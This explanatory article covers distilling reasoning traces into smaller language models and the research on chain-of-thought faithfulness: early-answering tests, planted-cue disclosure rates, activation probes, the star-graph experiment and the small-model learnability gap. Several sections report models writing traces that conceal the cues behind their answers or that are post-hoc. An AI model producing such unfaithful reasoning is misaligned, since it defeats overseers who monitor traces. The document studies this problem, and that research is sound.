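# Training language models on reasoning they cannot follow

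## What it means to train a model on reasoning it cannot follow

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Before answering a hard question, many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they might restate the problem, try a calculation, check it, or start again. The model predicts each token from everything written so far, so later steps can use intermediate results from the trace. People also read traces to find out why a model gave its answer, and safety researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by monitoring them. Both uses assume that the trace is related to how the model reached its answer.

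Developers often train a weaker model to reproduce reasoning traces that people or stronger models wrote. Some of these traces contain steps that the weaker model could not have worked out for itself, and it may learn the wording of those steps without the inference behind them.

### How a model comes to write reasoning

The usual way to copy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A developer collects pairs of a question *x* and a target text *y*, where the target is a trace *r* followed by an answer *a*. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower a loss. For a single pair, the loss that Yu, Guo and colleagues give in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) comes to

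$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model receives the question and the target text so far, and assigns a probability to the next token in the target. That token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training sums these penalties over each text and averages the sums over the dataset. The formula has no term for whether a step follows from the one before. Yu and colleagues nonetheless write in their survey that such training "compels the model to internalize intrinsic causal structures". This is a hope, because a lower loss guarantees only that the model predicts the text better. The survey also lists overfitting and limited generalisation among the known faults of plain imitation.

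Distillation is training of this kind in which a student model learns to reproduce texts from a stronger model, the teacher. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026, reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that distillation is in mainstream industrial use in China and noted that it is prevalent elsewhere too. A small student costs less to run than its teacher, and it learns more from reasoning traces than from answers alone. In NDTV Profit's *AI Distillation Dilemma*, Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, compares this to maths books, which teach far more when they print every step of the solutions than when they print only the results.

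Copying can also work better than training a small model directly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fine-tuned students with as few as 1.5 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company reported that these students outperformed the small models it had tried to train that way. Tramèr's comparison, however, assumes a reader who can follow the printed steps.

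Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without giving it example text to copy. The model writes a trace and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes simple rules for this check, such as matching the answer against a reference or executing the code. Although the model writes every step itself, the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a trace with nonsense in the middle receives the full reward if the answer is correct.

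Most reasoning models are trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company therefore began with a cold start, a round of SFT on a small set of long traces (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) puts the number of traces in the thousands. DeepSeek then applied RLVR, followed by a much larger round of SFT on about 600,000 reasoning samples that the model had written itself, with correct answers, and about 200,000 samples of other kinds. A last stage of reinforcement learning trained the model to be helpful and harmless. A finished model's trace can thus come partly from imitation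 and partly from rewarded practice, and a reader cannot tell from the text which parts came from which.

### When a trace is out of reach

A trace is within a student's reach if the student can work out each step from the question and the earlier steps. A trace that is within a large student's reach can be out of reach for a small one. Working out a step means finding it, which is harder than checking it. A small model given the line 8,051 = 83 × 97 may be able to confirm it by multiplying but be unable to find the factors itself.

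One reason a student model may be unable to follow a teacher's reasoning is that it lacks a fact the teacher used. Suppose the teacher's trace on a chemistry question states a compound's boiling point from memory and uses it in later steps. If the student never learned the boiling point and cannot derive it from the question, it can at best guess a plausible number.

A step can also require more computation than the student can do before writing it. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation it can do per token. A large teacher might write 4,817 × 3,926 = 18,911,542 without intermediate steps. A small student may have learned every rule of multiplication and still be unable to complete the calculation in the few tokens that the result takes up. It might succeed if the partial products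 were written out first.

A trace can also leave out work that the teacher did. If a mathematician tries six substitutions and writes up only the one that worked, the solution doesn't show how they found the key step. Editing can have the same effect. For some of its training data, DeepSeek had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite R1-Zero's traces to make them more readable. It is unknown whether those rewrites dropped anything important, but tidying can easily remove the false starts that explain a choice.

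The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can supply the missing fact, break the step into smaller ones, or restore the missing work. In practice the causes mix, and an experimenter often cannot tell which one is responsible for a failure. Developers do screen for something close to whether the student can follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe methods that drop examples too hard for the student, and others that choose the teacher responses to which the student already gives the highest probability. Probability is a loose proxy for following the reasoning, because a stock phrase such as "by symmetry" can be highly probable to a student that cannot identify the symmetry.

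### Three properties under one word

Papers on whether traces can be trusted mostly use the term "faithfulness", but with different meanings. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) sorts much of the earlier work into tests of whether the answer depends on the trace and tests of whether the trace mentions influential parts of the prompt. Whether the steps are logically sound is a separate question.

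Dependence means that changing or removing the content of the trace changes the answer. Reasoning is load-bearing if it has this property and decorative if it does not. A trace is often decorative because it is post-hoc, meaning that the model settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. Disclosure means that the trace mentions the factors that influenced the answer. Validity means that the steps are correct and support the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) separates two ways validity can fail: the answer follows from the premises but a premise is false, or the premises are true but the answer does not follow from them.

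A trace can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. For example, a prompt could contain a question about how many eggs fit in 7 rows of 8, the options 54, 56 and 63, and a remark about which option a professor favours.

- Dependence alone: the professor favours 54. The trace runs "7 times 8 is 54, so the answer is 54" and never mentions the professor, although the remark is what skewed the multiplication. The model takes its answer from that line, so that if an experimenter writes 63 there, the answer becomes 63.
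- Disclosure alone: the professor again favours 54, and the trace runs "The professor thinks it is 54, and 7 times 8 is 54." The remark had settled the matter beforehand, and the model would answer 54 with the trace deleted.
- Validity alone: the professor favours 56, and the trace runs "7 times 8 is 56." The arithmetic is right, but the model took 56 from the remark and would have given it with no trace at all.

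A trace that is valid but that the model does not depend on is a problem for anyone monitoring the model, because nothing in the text looks wrong. A correct answer is also little evidence that the model relied on valid reasoning. Liu and colleagues measured whether the earlier steps a model relies on are the ones that logically support its next step, which combines dependence with one part of validity. They found only weak or inconsistent links between that score and getting the answer right.

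### Testing what a trace does

A reader or a program can judge a trace's validity by checking its steps, but testing whether the model's answer depends on those steps requires an experiment on the model. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two widely used tests of this dependence. The experiments used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice tasks, on which the model's traces averaged four sentences.

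The early-answering test cut each trace off after every sentence in turn, had the model answer immediately, and measured how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. How much the answers depended on the traces was a poor guide to how much the traces improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on them more than on any other task except algebra.

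For the other test, they had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, let the original model continue from there, and checked its final answer. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model originally multiplied the two and got the correct answer, 7.2%. When the 24% in its reasoning was changed to 20%, the model got 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

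Those percentages describe one chat model from 2023 with very short traces, and should not be generalized to models that RLVR has since trained to reason at length. The methods are still in use, however. *CASE* (2026) uses early answering and another of Lanham and colleagues' tests, which replaces the whole trace with dots. It also adds a reverse test, which keeps the trace but changes the question to see whether the answer still changes. Researchers have also turned such interventions into numerical scores for dependence and for sufficiency, meaning whether the trace is enough to produce the answer.

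A model that gives the same answer when its reasoning trace is cut short did not need the missing steps, but it had not necessarily settled on the answer before the trace began. If the trace is cut after "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5", for example, the model may simply do the multiplication. An answer that stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the trace is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the error or ignored the line.

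Changed answers are better evidence, but only of how the text can affect answers when someone has altered it, which may differ from its effect in an ordinary run. Cox and colleagues found that the two can differ widely when they tested five small chat models on four yes-or-no tasks. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Yet on the task of spotting anachronisms, a substitute trace containing an argument for the wrong answer overturned more than half of the answers in every model, although the models did not need their own reasoning for that task.

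To test whether a trace discloses what changed the model's answer, an experimenter has to know the cause, and the simplest way is to plant one. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava added cues to prompts, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, that always favoured an option the model had not chosen. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, and had another model judge whether the trace mentioned the cue. At least 80% of the traces did not. But when they replaced those traces with dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. A trace that never mentions a cue can therefore still affect the answer. The cue may act through the trace by altering one of its steps, as the professor's remark altered the multiplication of the eggs.

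Measured disclosure rates also depend heavily on the classifier. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 traces from 12 models, all from cases in which a cue had switched the answer. A keyword matcher found disclosure in 74.4% of them. The matcher combined with a panel of language models found it in 82.6%, and a single model instructed to count only cues that served as a reason found it in 69.7%. One model ranked first under the second method and seventh under the third.

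The kind of cue matters at least as much. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with planted cues also doesn't measure any other influences on the model.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its activations (the internal numbers it computes at each token) instead of its text. Cox and colleagues applied a probe at the last token before the trace. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The score exceeded 0.9 in 14 of their 20 combinations. On logical deduction, where writing a trace improved accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

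Task difficulty also matters in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues probed DeepSeek-R1 as it wrote. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, they could decode the final answer near the start of the trace, well before another model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the probe and of the model reading the text rose almost together.

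A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. Cox and colleagues tried to find out whether the model uses it by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found. This often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes invented a premise to support the new one. In one trace, it described Lionel Messi as a basketball player. However, they pushed the activations at every token, including those of the answer itself, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

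When a probe fails to find an answer in a model's activations, the answer may still be there. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, linear probes that used activations from one token at a time did little better than chance, but probes that pooled activations across the trace recovered the answer from the same models.

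## Why imitation can teach the wording of a step without the step

When a teacher's next words depend on something the student does not know, the student can still lower its loss by guessing, and it learns to put the guess in the teacher's words. Leo Gao described this problem in the online essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a model to give high probability to what a demonstrator did, and SFT on a teacher's traces is one example.

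### A guess in a confident voice

Gao gives the example of a human demonstrator who has more common sense than the model. The human rarely needs to ask about everyday matters, so the demonstrations contain few such questions. The model learns to ask just as rarely, although it needs the answers more often. When it should ask, it guesses instead and continues as if the guess were fact.

Write *x* for what the student can see, *h* for what only the teacher knows, and *y* for what the teacher writes next. The student reaches its lowest possible loss with

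$$p^*(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, h).$$

Here *P*(*h* | *x*) is how often each *h* occurs with *x* in the training data. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the real frequencies. Many training examples look identical to the student up to some token and then continue differently, and the sum gives the frequencies of those continuations. The best imitator therefore outputs the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything it cannot know. Gao adds that sampling from this average is the same as drawing a value of *h* at random and then acting as if one had observed it.

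The word "average" can mislead here, because the student writes each figure as often as it appears in training, rather than writing the mean or a range. In the chemistry trace that states a boiling point from memory, suppose the figure is 78 °C in 50% of the training examples the student cannot tell apart, 82 °C in 30% and 97 °C in 20%. The student then writes "the boiling point is 78 °C" in half of its traces and one of the other figures in the rest. It never writes "I do not know the boiling point", because the teacher always had the figure and so no training example says this.

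The student's uncertainty still shows in how it spreads probability over the three numbers, and anyone who sampled the same trace ten times would notice it, but a person reading a single trace sees only a flat statement. Gao writes that the model will "silently roll the dice and then pretend nothing ever happened". The tone of a trace can also matter for accuracy. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that maths scores fell sharply after training on correct traces whose writer could see the solution and so rarely expressed doubt.

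*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the formula for agents that copy a better-informed teacher, such as a navigation program with access to the map. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves it for a language model that learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher with extra information in its prompt. The second paper also shows that the loss remaining at the optimum equals the information about *h* that the teacher's next token carries. Further training cannot remove this loss unless the student somehow obtains *h*.

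An example from Weihs and colleagues shows how poorly the average can perform. An agent faces four doors. One hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a fixed code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two a penalty of 2, and the door with the reward changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows which door that is and goes through it. Its imitator doesn't know, so it picks one of the three free doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. It could have earned 1 every time by working out the code, which the teacher never had any reason to do. Reinforcement learning afterwards starts from a worse position than if the agent had never imitated anyone, because the agent has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. The example is designed to make imitation look bad, and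 Weihs and colleagues say that imitation followed by reinforcement learning has worked very well in practice, including in Go.

### From missing facts to missing inferences

The student cannot get the boiling point from the question, but the question 47 × 86 determines its product. If *h* is the product, *P*(*h* | *x*) is 1 for the right number and 0 for every other. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best possible imitator writes the right number.

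The same problem arises because a real student can do only so much computation before it has to write the next token. Gao briefly argues that an agent has this problem if it has more "logical uncertainty" than the human, meaning that it is less sure what follows from the same information. If it learns when to use a calculator by copying a human, it will use one too often or too rarely for its own skill at mental arithmetic. To apply the formula here, we have to replace *P*(*h* | *x*) with the best guess about *h* that the student can compute from *x*. This extension is an inference that neither proof covers. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their own case, where the problem determines its reference solution. A capable enough student could therefore work out what the solution contains, and their result concerns students that cannot.

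Their experiments give an idea of how much a real student is missing. They cut off failed attempts at maths problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, partway through and had the model continue from there. It reached the correct answer in 37% of continuations with only the problem in its prompt, and in 77% with the reference solution as well. Some of that gain was copying, since adding just the final answer, without any working, raised the figure to 61%. On attempts that had originally ended correctly, the solution made little difference (99% with it, 95% without). The larger Qwen3-4B, continuing its own failed attempts, reached the correct answer in 67% of continuations with the solution and 50% without. The extra information thus helped most where the student failed on its own, and helped the larger student less, as one would expect if inference is what the student lacks.

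Imitation can still work well under some conditions. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount a theorem that when the student can represent the teacher's behaviour and the teacher makes no errors, simple imitation is as good as any method, and the number of demonstrations it needs does not grow with the length of the task. They note that a small student distilled from a large teacher may be unable to represent the teacher's behaviour.

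### What becomes of the answer

In an invented example, a teacher's trace includes the step "47 × 86 = 4042". The student cannot multiply two-digit numbers in the few tokens available, but it has learned that the product should be near 4,000 and should end in 2, since 7 × 6 ends in 2. So it writes "47 × 86 = 3982". It has learned to put a plausible number where the product goes without learning to multiply.

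The student learns to predict the second half of the line from the text that precedes it in training. In SFT that text is always the teacher's, which is called teacher forcing. When the student learns to predict the final 3, the text therefore contains the teacher's product, 4042, and never the student's own, 3982. If the student can take the remainder of a four-digit number, the written product always leads to the right answer, so the student learns to rely on it.

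After training, the student has only its own text to work from. It writes the product as 3982, correctly takes the remainder, and answers 6. The answer depends on the trace, and the last step follows from the one before, but the product is wrong, so the answer is too. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the underlying mismatch, usually called exposure bias, in which a model trains on correct text but then has to continue from its own, so one mistake can lead to a series of others. Experiments on the students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggest that they rely heavily on their traces, as this account would predict.

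A weaker student might be unable to take the remainder of 4042 either. It then can't use the written product and can only guess the answer from the question, so the trace has no effect on its answer.

A student can also learn the wording of a step without the step because it has a shortcut. In this problem, it can reduce each factor before multiplying. Dividing 47 by 7 leaves 5, dividing 86 by 7 leaves 2, and 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves 3. A student that had learned to do this internally could write "47 × 86 = 3982; 3982 mod 7 = 3". The answer is right, but both equations are false, and a developer who checks only answers would keep the trace as a success. Teacher forcing works against this outcome because the teacher's product is always correct, so the student can always use it to find the remainder. The student is likely to use the shortcut only if it already had it or finds it easier to learn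 than taking the remainder of a four-digit number.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised this concern in early distillation work, in *SCOTT*. Many question-answering datasets let a model guess the answer from superficial features of the question, and a student may then treat writing the reasoning and giving the answer as "two independent processes". To prevent this, they had the teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, write reasoning in support of a wrong answer, and trained 3-billion-parameter students to give that wrong answer when given that reasoning. Because the same question now had different answers depending on the reasoning, the students could no longer rely on the question alone.

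On four datasets, the students' accuracy stayed about the same, but their traces became more useful to another model for predicting their answers. This measures whether the trace and the answer agree, and a trace written after the answer was chosen could also agree with it. Correcting the reasoning improved these students' answers more than it did for students trained in the ordinary way, which is better evidence that their answers depended on the reasoning.

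### Adding a reward for correct answers

Suppose the developer now gives the student that can take remainders a round of RLVR. Let *p* be the chance that its product is right. If it answers from the written product, it succeeds whenever the product is right, and otherwise by luck about one time in seven:

$$\text{accuracy} = p + \frac{1-p}{7}.$$

If the student's product is right 20% of the time, using the trace gives the right answer about 31% of the time. Suppose the student has also partly learned the shortcut, and answering directly from the question is right 40% of the time. Answering directly earns more reward, so training makes it more common, and the student learns to ignore its product. It may well keep writing one, but training doesn't correct it, because RLVR checks only the answer.

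If the product is right 60% of the time, using the trace is about 66% accurate, which is better than guessing directly. The two routes are equally accurate when the product is right 30% of the time. The same reward can therefore make copied reasoning matter more or less, depending on how well the student could do the hard step when reinforcement learning began. Chess involves a similar choice between picking a move outright and working through lines of play.

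Among other simplifications, this calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly, so that one wrong product in seven still gives the right remainder. If a student always got the last digit right and was never off by 70 or more, its wrong products would never give the right remainder, because its errors would be multiples of 10 smaller than 70, and none of those is a multiple of 7. Using the trace at *p* = 0.2, that student would get the right remainder exactly 20% of the time.

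Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what the model sometimes does. A student that always reads its product after SFT might never try the direct route, even if that route would earn much more reward. *p* can also change. If the student happens to write out 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282 before adding in some attempts, those attempts succeed more often, and training reinforces them. The student would then have broken a step it can't do into steps it can, without a teacher showing it how.

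### The star-graph experiment

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates in a controlled task that a model can learn every easy step of a solution and miss the hard one. The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central node. The nodes have random numbers as labels, and the goal is the last node on one of the paths. The prompt lists the connections in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them.

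Suppose the paths are 12 → 45 → 8 → 60 and 12 → 7 → 31 → 22, and the goal is 60. The answer is 12, 45, 8, 60. An easy way to find it is to start at 60 and walk back, since 8 leads to 60, 45 leads to 8, and 12 leads to 45. But the model must write the path forwards, so it has to finish this walk internally before it writes 45. Each later node is simple because the model can look up the one connection that leads out of the previous node and copy its other end.

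During training, teacher forcing always supplies the correct 45, so the model can predict all the later nodes by looking up connections, without finding out where the path is meant to go. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Only the choice of the first node still requires the backward walk, and once the model can predict the later nodes by lookup, the only signal left for learning the walk is whether that one choice was right. A single faulty step makes the result of the walk useless, so a model that has most of the procedure right gets no credit for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under certain assumptions, finding the right procedure then takes time exponential in the length of the path.

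They trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 graphs each, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The largest model, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, had these results on paths of five nodes, including the start:

| GPT-2 Large, accuracy in % | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, whole path correct | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
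| Follows a randomly chosen first node to the end of its path | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Trained on the first node only | 50.2 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Trained without the correct answer as input | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Trained to write the path backwards | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Ordinary training left the model choosing the first node at random, even though it had fitted its training graphs perfectly. Its accuracy was close to the 50%, 20% and 10% that chance would give. In the second row, the experimenters supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node, and the model followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there. A typical wrong answer therefore follows real connections to the wrong node. Someone who checked each step against the graph would find no mistake until the last node turned out not to be the goal.

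The third row shows that the model did no better on the first node when the easy nodes were removed from the task, so they were not distracting it from something it could otherwise have learned. The cheat hurts because it stops the later nodes from helping the model learn the backward walk.

Each remedy in the table either stops the model from cheating or removes its need to plan. One replaces the correct path in the input with a row of dummy symbols, so the model has to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked backwards. But it failed completely on graphs with 20 paths and on graphs with two paths of 20 nodes. Of the two models trained from scratch, one solved only the simplest graph and the other solved none. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, also notes that this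 remedy did not work consistently.

Writing the path backwards was much more reliable. The model writes out the backward walk with one lookup per node, so no step needs more than it can do at once. The original answer leaves out this walk, even though its first step depends on it.

The failure is easy to reproduce, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a textbook adversarial example to next-token learning. Newer training methods do better by having the model predict further ahead. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary training again failed on all four graph shapes, and a method that also predicts the order of upcoming tokens was the only one to perfectly solve the shape with five paths of five nodes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports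 that a model trained to predict its own next internal state succeeded on every shape tested. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined the internals of small transformers trained to predict two tokens at once and found that they solved the task by working backwards from the goal.

The star graph differs from the multiplication example because the models could carry out the backward walk, as the remedies show, but ordinary training failed to teach it. In the multiplication example, no amount of training would let the student do the step in the tokens it has. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they do not know whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They expect that earlier practice at step-by-step path-finding could make the task easy. They also conjecture that models trained on novels would write arbitrary plot twists, because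 the twist comes before the backstory that explains it.

### Backtracking

In the star graph, a model that picks the wrong first node has failed, but a model that writes a long trace can backtrack from a dead end if it has learned how. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a theorem about which kind of training teaches backtracking, using a graph similar to the star.

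*W* branches lead from a fork to *W* possible targets. Each branch is a chain of *K* links, and each link has *L* parallel routes between the same two points. The model is far simpler than a language model because it chooses each move based only on the previous one. Initially, it makes only legal moves and chooses among them with equal probability. Its choices don't depend on the requested target, so it can find that target only by trying branches until one works.

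The SFT data consists of shortest paths to the targets. The teacher's path always takes the correct branch for a reason the student cannot use, so the student picks branches at random, which is another instance of Gao's average. The student also learns to move forward at every point, and its forward moves become perfect. No example shows a backward move, so SFT does not change the student's behaviour when facing backwards.

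That combination makes it hard for the model to leave a wrong branch once it has reached the end. Each time it backs up across a link, one move continues the retreat and *L* moves turn it around, and it picks evenly among them. If it turns around, it follows its training back to the dead end and has to start the retreat again. To get out, it must choose the retreating move about as many times in a row as there are links in the branch.

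Wei and Kim prove that for *W* branches of *K* links, with *L* routes per link, the expected number of moves to the target grows in proportion to *W* × *L*^*K* after SFT. After RLVR, which teaches the model to keep retreating until it reaches the fork, it grows only in proportion to *W* × *K*. In their simulation with 15 branches of 15 links and five routes per link, the RLVR model's search settled at about 900 moves. For a problem of that size, *L*^*K* is about 30 billion.

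The reward in this proof is a point for reaching the target minus a penalty for every move. Each attempt runs until it reaches the target, so all attempts earn the same point and only the penalty teaches the model to backtrack. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to have the same effect but do not prove it. An outside program that stops the model from repeating a move removes most of the SFT model's disadvantage, leaving it slower by a factor of about *L*.

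This model differs greatly from a language model, which reads the question and can use everything it has written so far. The experiments only simulate the same graph. The theorem also concerns how fast a search reaches its target, not whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it, because in this model the path is the answer.

Wei and Kim's last theorem shows that the fault is in the data. If the developer fine-tunes the starting model on the RLVR model's traces, including the wrong branches and retreats, it learns to backtrack as efficiently as the RLVR model without any reinforcement learning. A polished solution to a maths problem, like the shortest path, leaves out the false starts, while the long traces that developers distil from reasoning models often keep them.

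## Small models trained on the long reasoning of large ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that large students learned more from long traces, false starts included, than from short, polished solutions, but students with 3 billion parameters or fewer scored lower after training on the long traces. They called this the small model learnability gap, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as an established phenomenon. Later experiments suggest that at least some of the small students' loss came from the length of the traces and from fine-tuning itself, rather than from steps the students could not follow.

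### Long and short traces, large and small teachers

Li and colleagues trained ten student models, six from the Qwen2.5 family and four from the Llama family, on problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. To compare long traces with short ones, they used two 32-billion-parameter teachers, QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long traces in which it checks and revises its work, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes brief solutions. To compare large teachers with small ones, they used Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. They kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had answered correctly, so wrong answers in the training data cannot explain the differences.

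Each score below is the student's average percentage accuracy on five maths tests, which range from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. The number before "B" in a student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
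| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five student models with 3B parameters or fewer did better after training on short traces, by under one point to about seven points, while all five larger students did better with long traces. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is hard to attribute to chance, because on the 5,000 test problems of MATH alone it scored 41.6% after long traces and 52.3% after short ones.

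The evidence on teacher size is much weaker. Both 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with teachers from the Gemma and Llama families, and across all three families the small students did better with the smaller teacher in 10 of 15 cases. Thirteen of the 15 differences were under two points in either direction, and only one was over three. That difference was 3.5 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 2.5 of those points came from a single 40-question test, on which the student got five more questions right after learning from the small teacher.

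### What the untrained students could already do

Li and colleagues compared the same student model after different kinds of training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran the Qwen experiments with the published code and data, and also tested the students before any distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse. The original comparison therefore mostly showed which training harmed the student less, and a developer who wanted the best small maths model would often have done better to use the student without distillation.

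Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish why the students got worse. The students had already been trained extensively, and copying a few thousand solutions in another model's style may have overwritten some of what they had learned. The solutions may also have been worse than their earlier training examples.

They criticise two more choices in the original design. Keeping only the problems that both teachers solved removes a strong teacher's main advantage, its correct solutions to harder problems. That filter makes sense for isolating the effect of the reasoning's style, but a developer choosing a teacher would use everything the teacher got right. Some students were also larger than their teachers, which defeats the purpose of distilling to save money. In the small-teacher condition, for example, the 32B student learned from a 3B model. It is therefore unsurprising that large students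 did better with the large teacher.

The small students still scored lower after training on long traces than after training on short traces for the same problems. But many of them gained nothing from either kind, so the gap no longer looks like a smaller gain from long reasoning.

The missing baseline also affects Li and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% after training on the mixture, 40.3% on long traces alone and 43.4% on short ones alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 35.1%, 32.5% and 33.1% respectively. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio raised Qwen2.5-3B to 45.8%, about six points above either teacher alone. Students trained on the long-short mixture kept some of the branching of long traces ("Alternatively...") but wrote 1,249 tokens on average, compared with 3,385 after training on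 long traces and 576 after short ones.

However, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixture runs processed ten times as many examples per update, and so updated the student's weights only a tenth as often. If training harms the student, fewer updates will look like an improvement whatever the data. When they retrained a 7B student on the large teacher's solutions alone with the larger batches, it matched or beat the student trained on the mixture of teachers. They did not repeat this for the 3B students or for the mixture of long and short traces. Some of those gains may be real, but the original comparison cannot separate them from the effect of fewer updates.

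### A retest where distillation helps

Kajitsuka and colleagues tested whether the gap matters when distillation is worth doing, using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks such as sorting words, tracking swapped objects and closing brackets. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. They kept every correct solution from each teacher as training data. The students ranged from 0.5B to 7B parameters, and all were smaller than their teachers.

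A task counted as showing the gap if the less capable teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew. The comparison of a 14B teacher with a 72B one showed the gap on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. The comparison of short traces with long ones showed it on only 2 of 10, and the comparison of 9B and 27B Gemma teachers showed it on 1 of 5.

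This nearly reverses the original result, in which length had a clear effect and teacher size a faint one. One likely reason is that the long traces in the retest were not very long. The 0.5B students wrote 449 tokens on average when trained by the long-reasoning teacher and 299 when trained by the short-reasoning one, whereas the difference in Li and colleagues' experiment was nearly sixfold. The retest therefore provides little evidence about traces of several thousand tokens.

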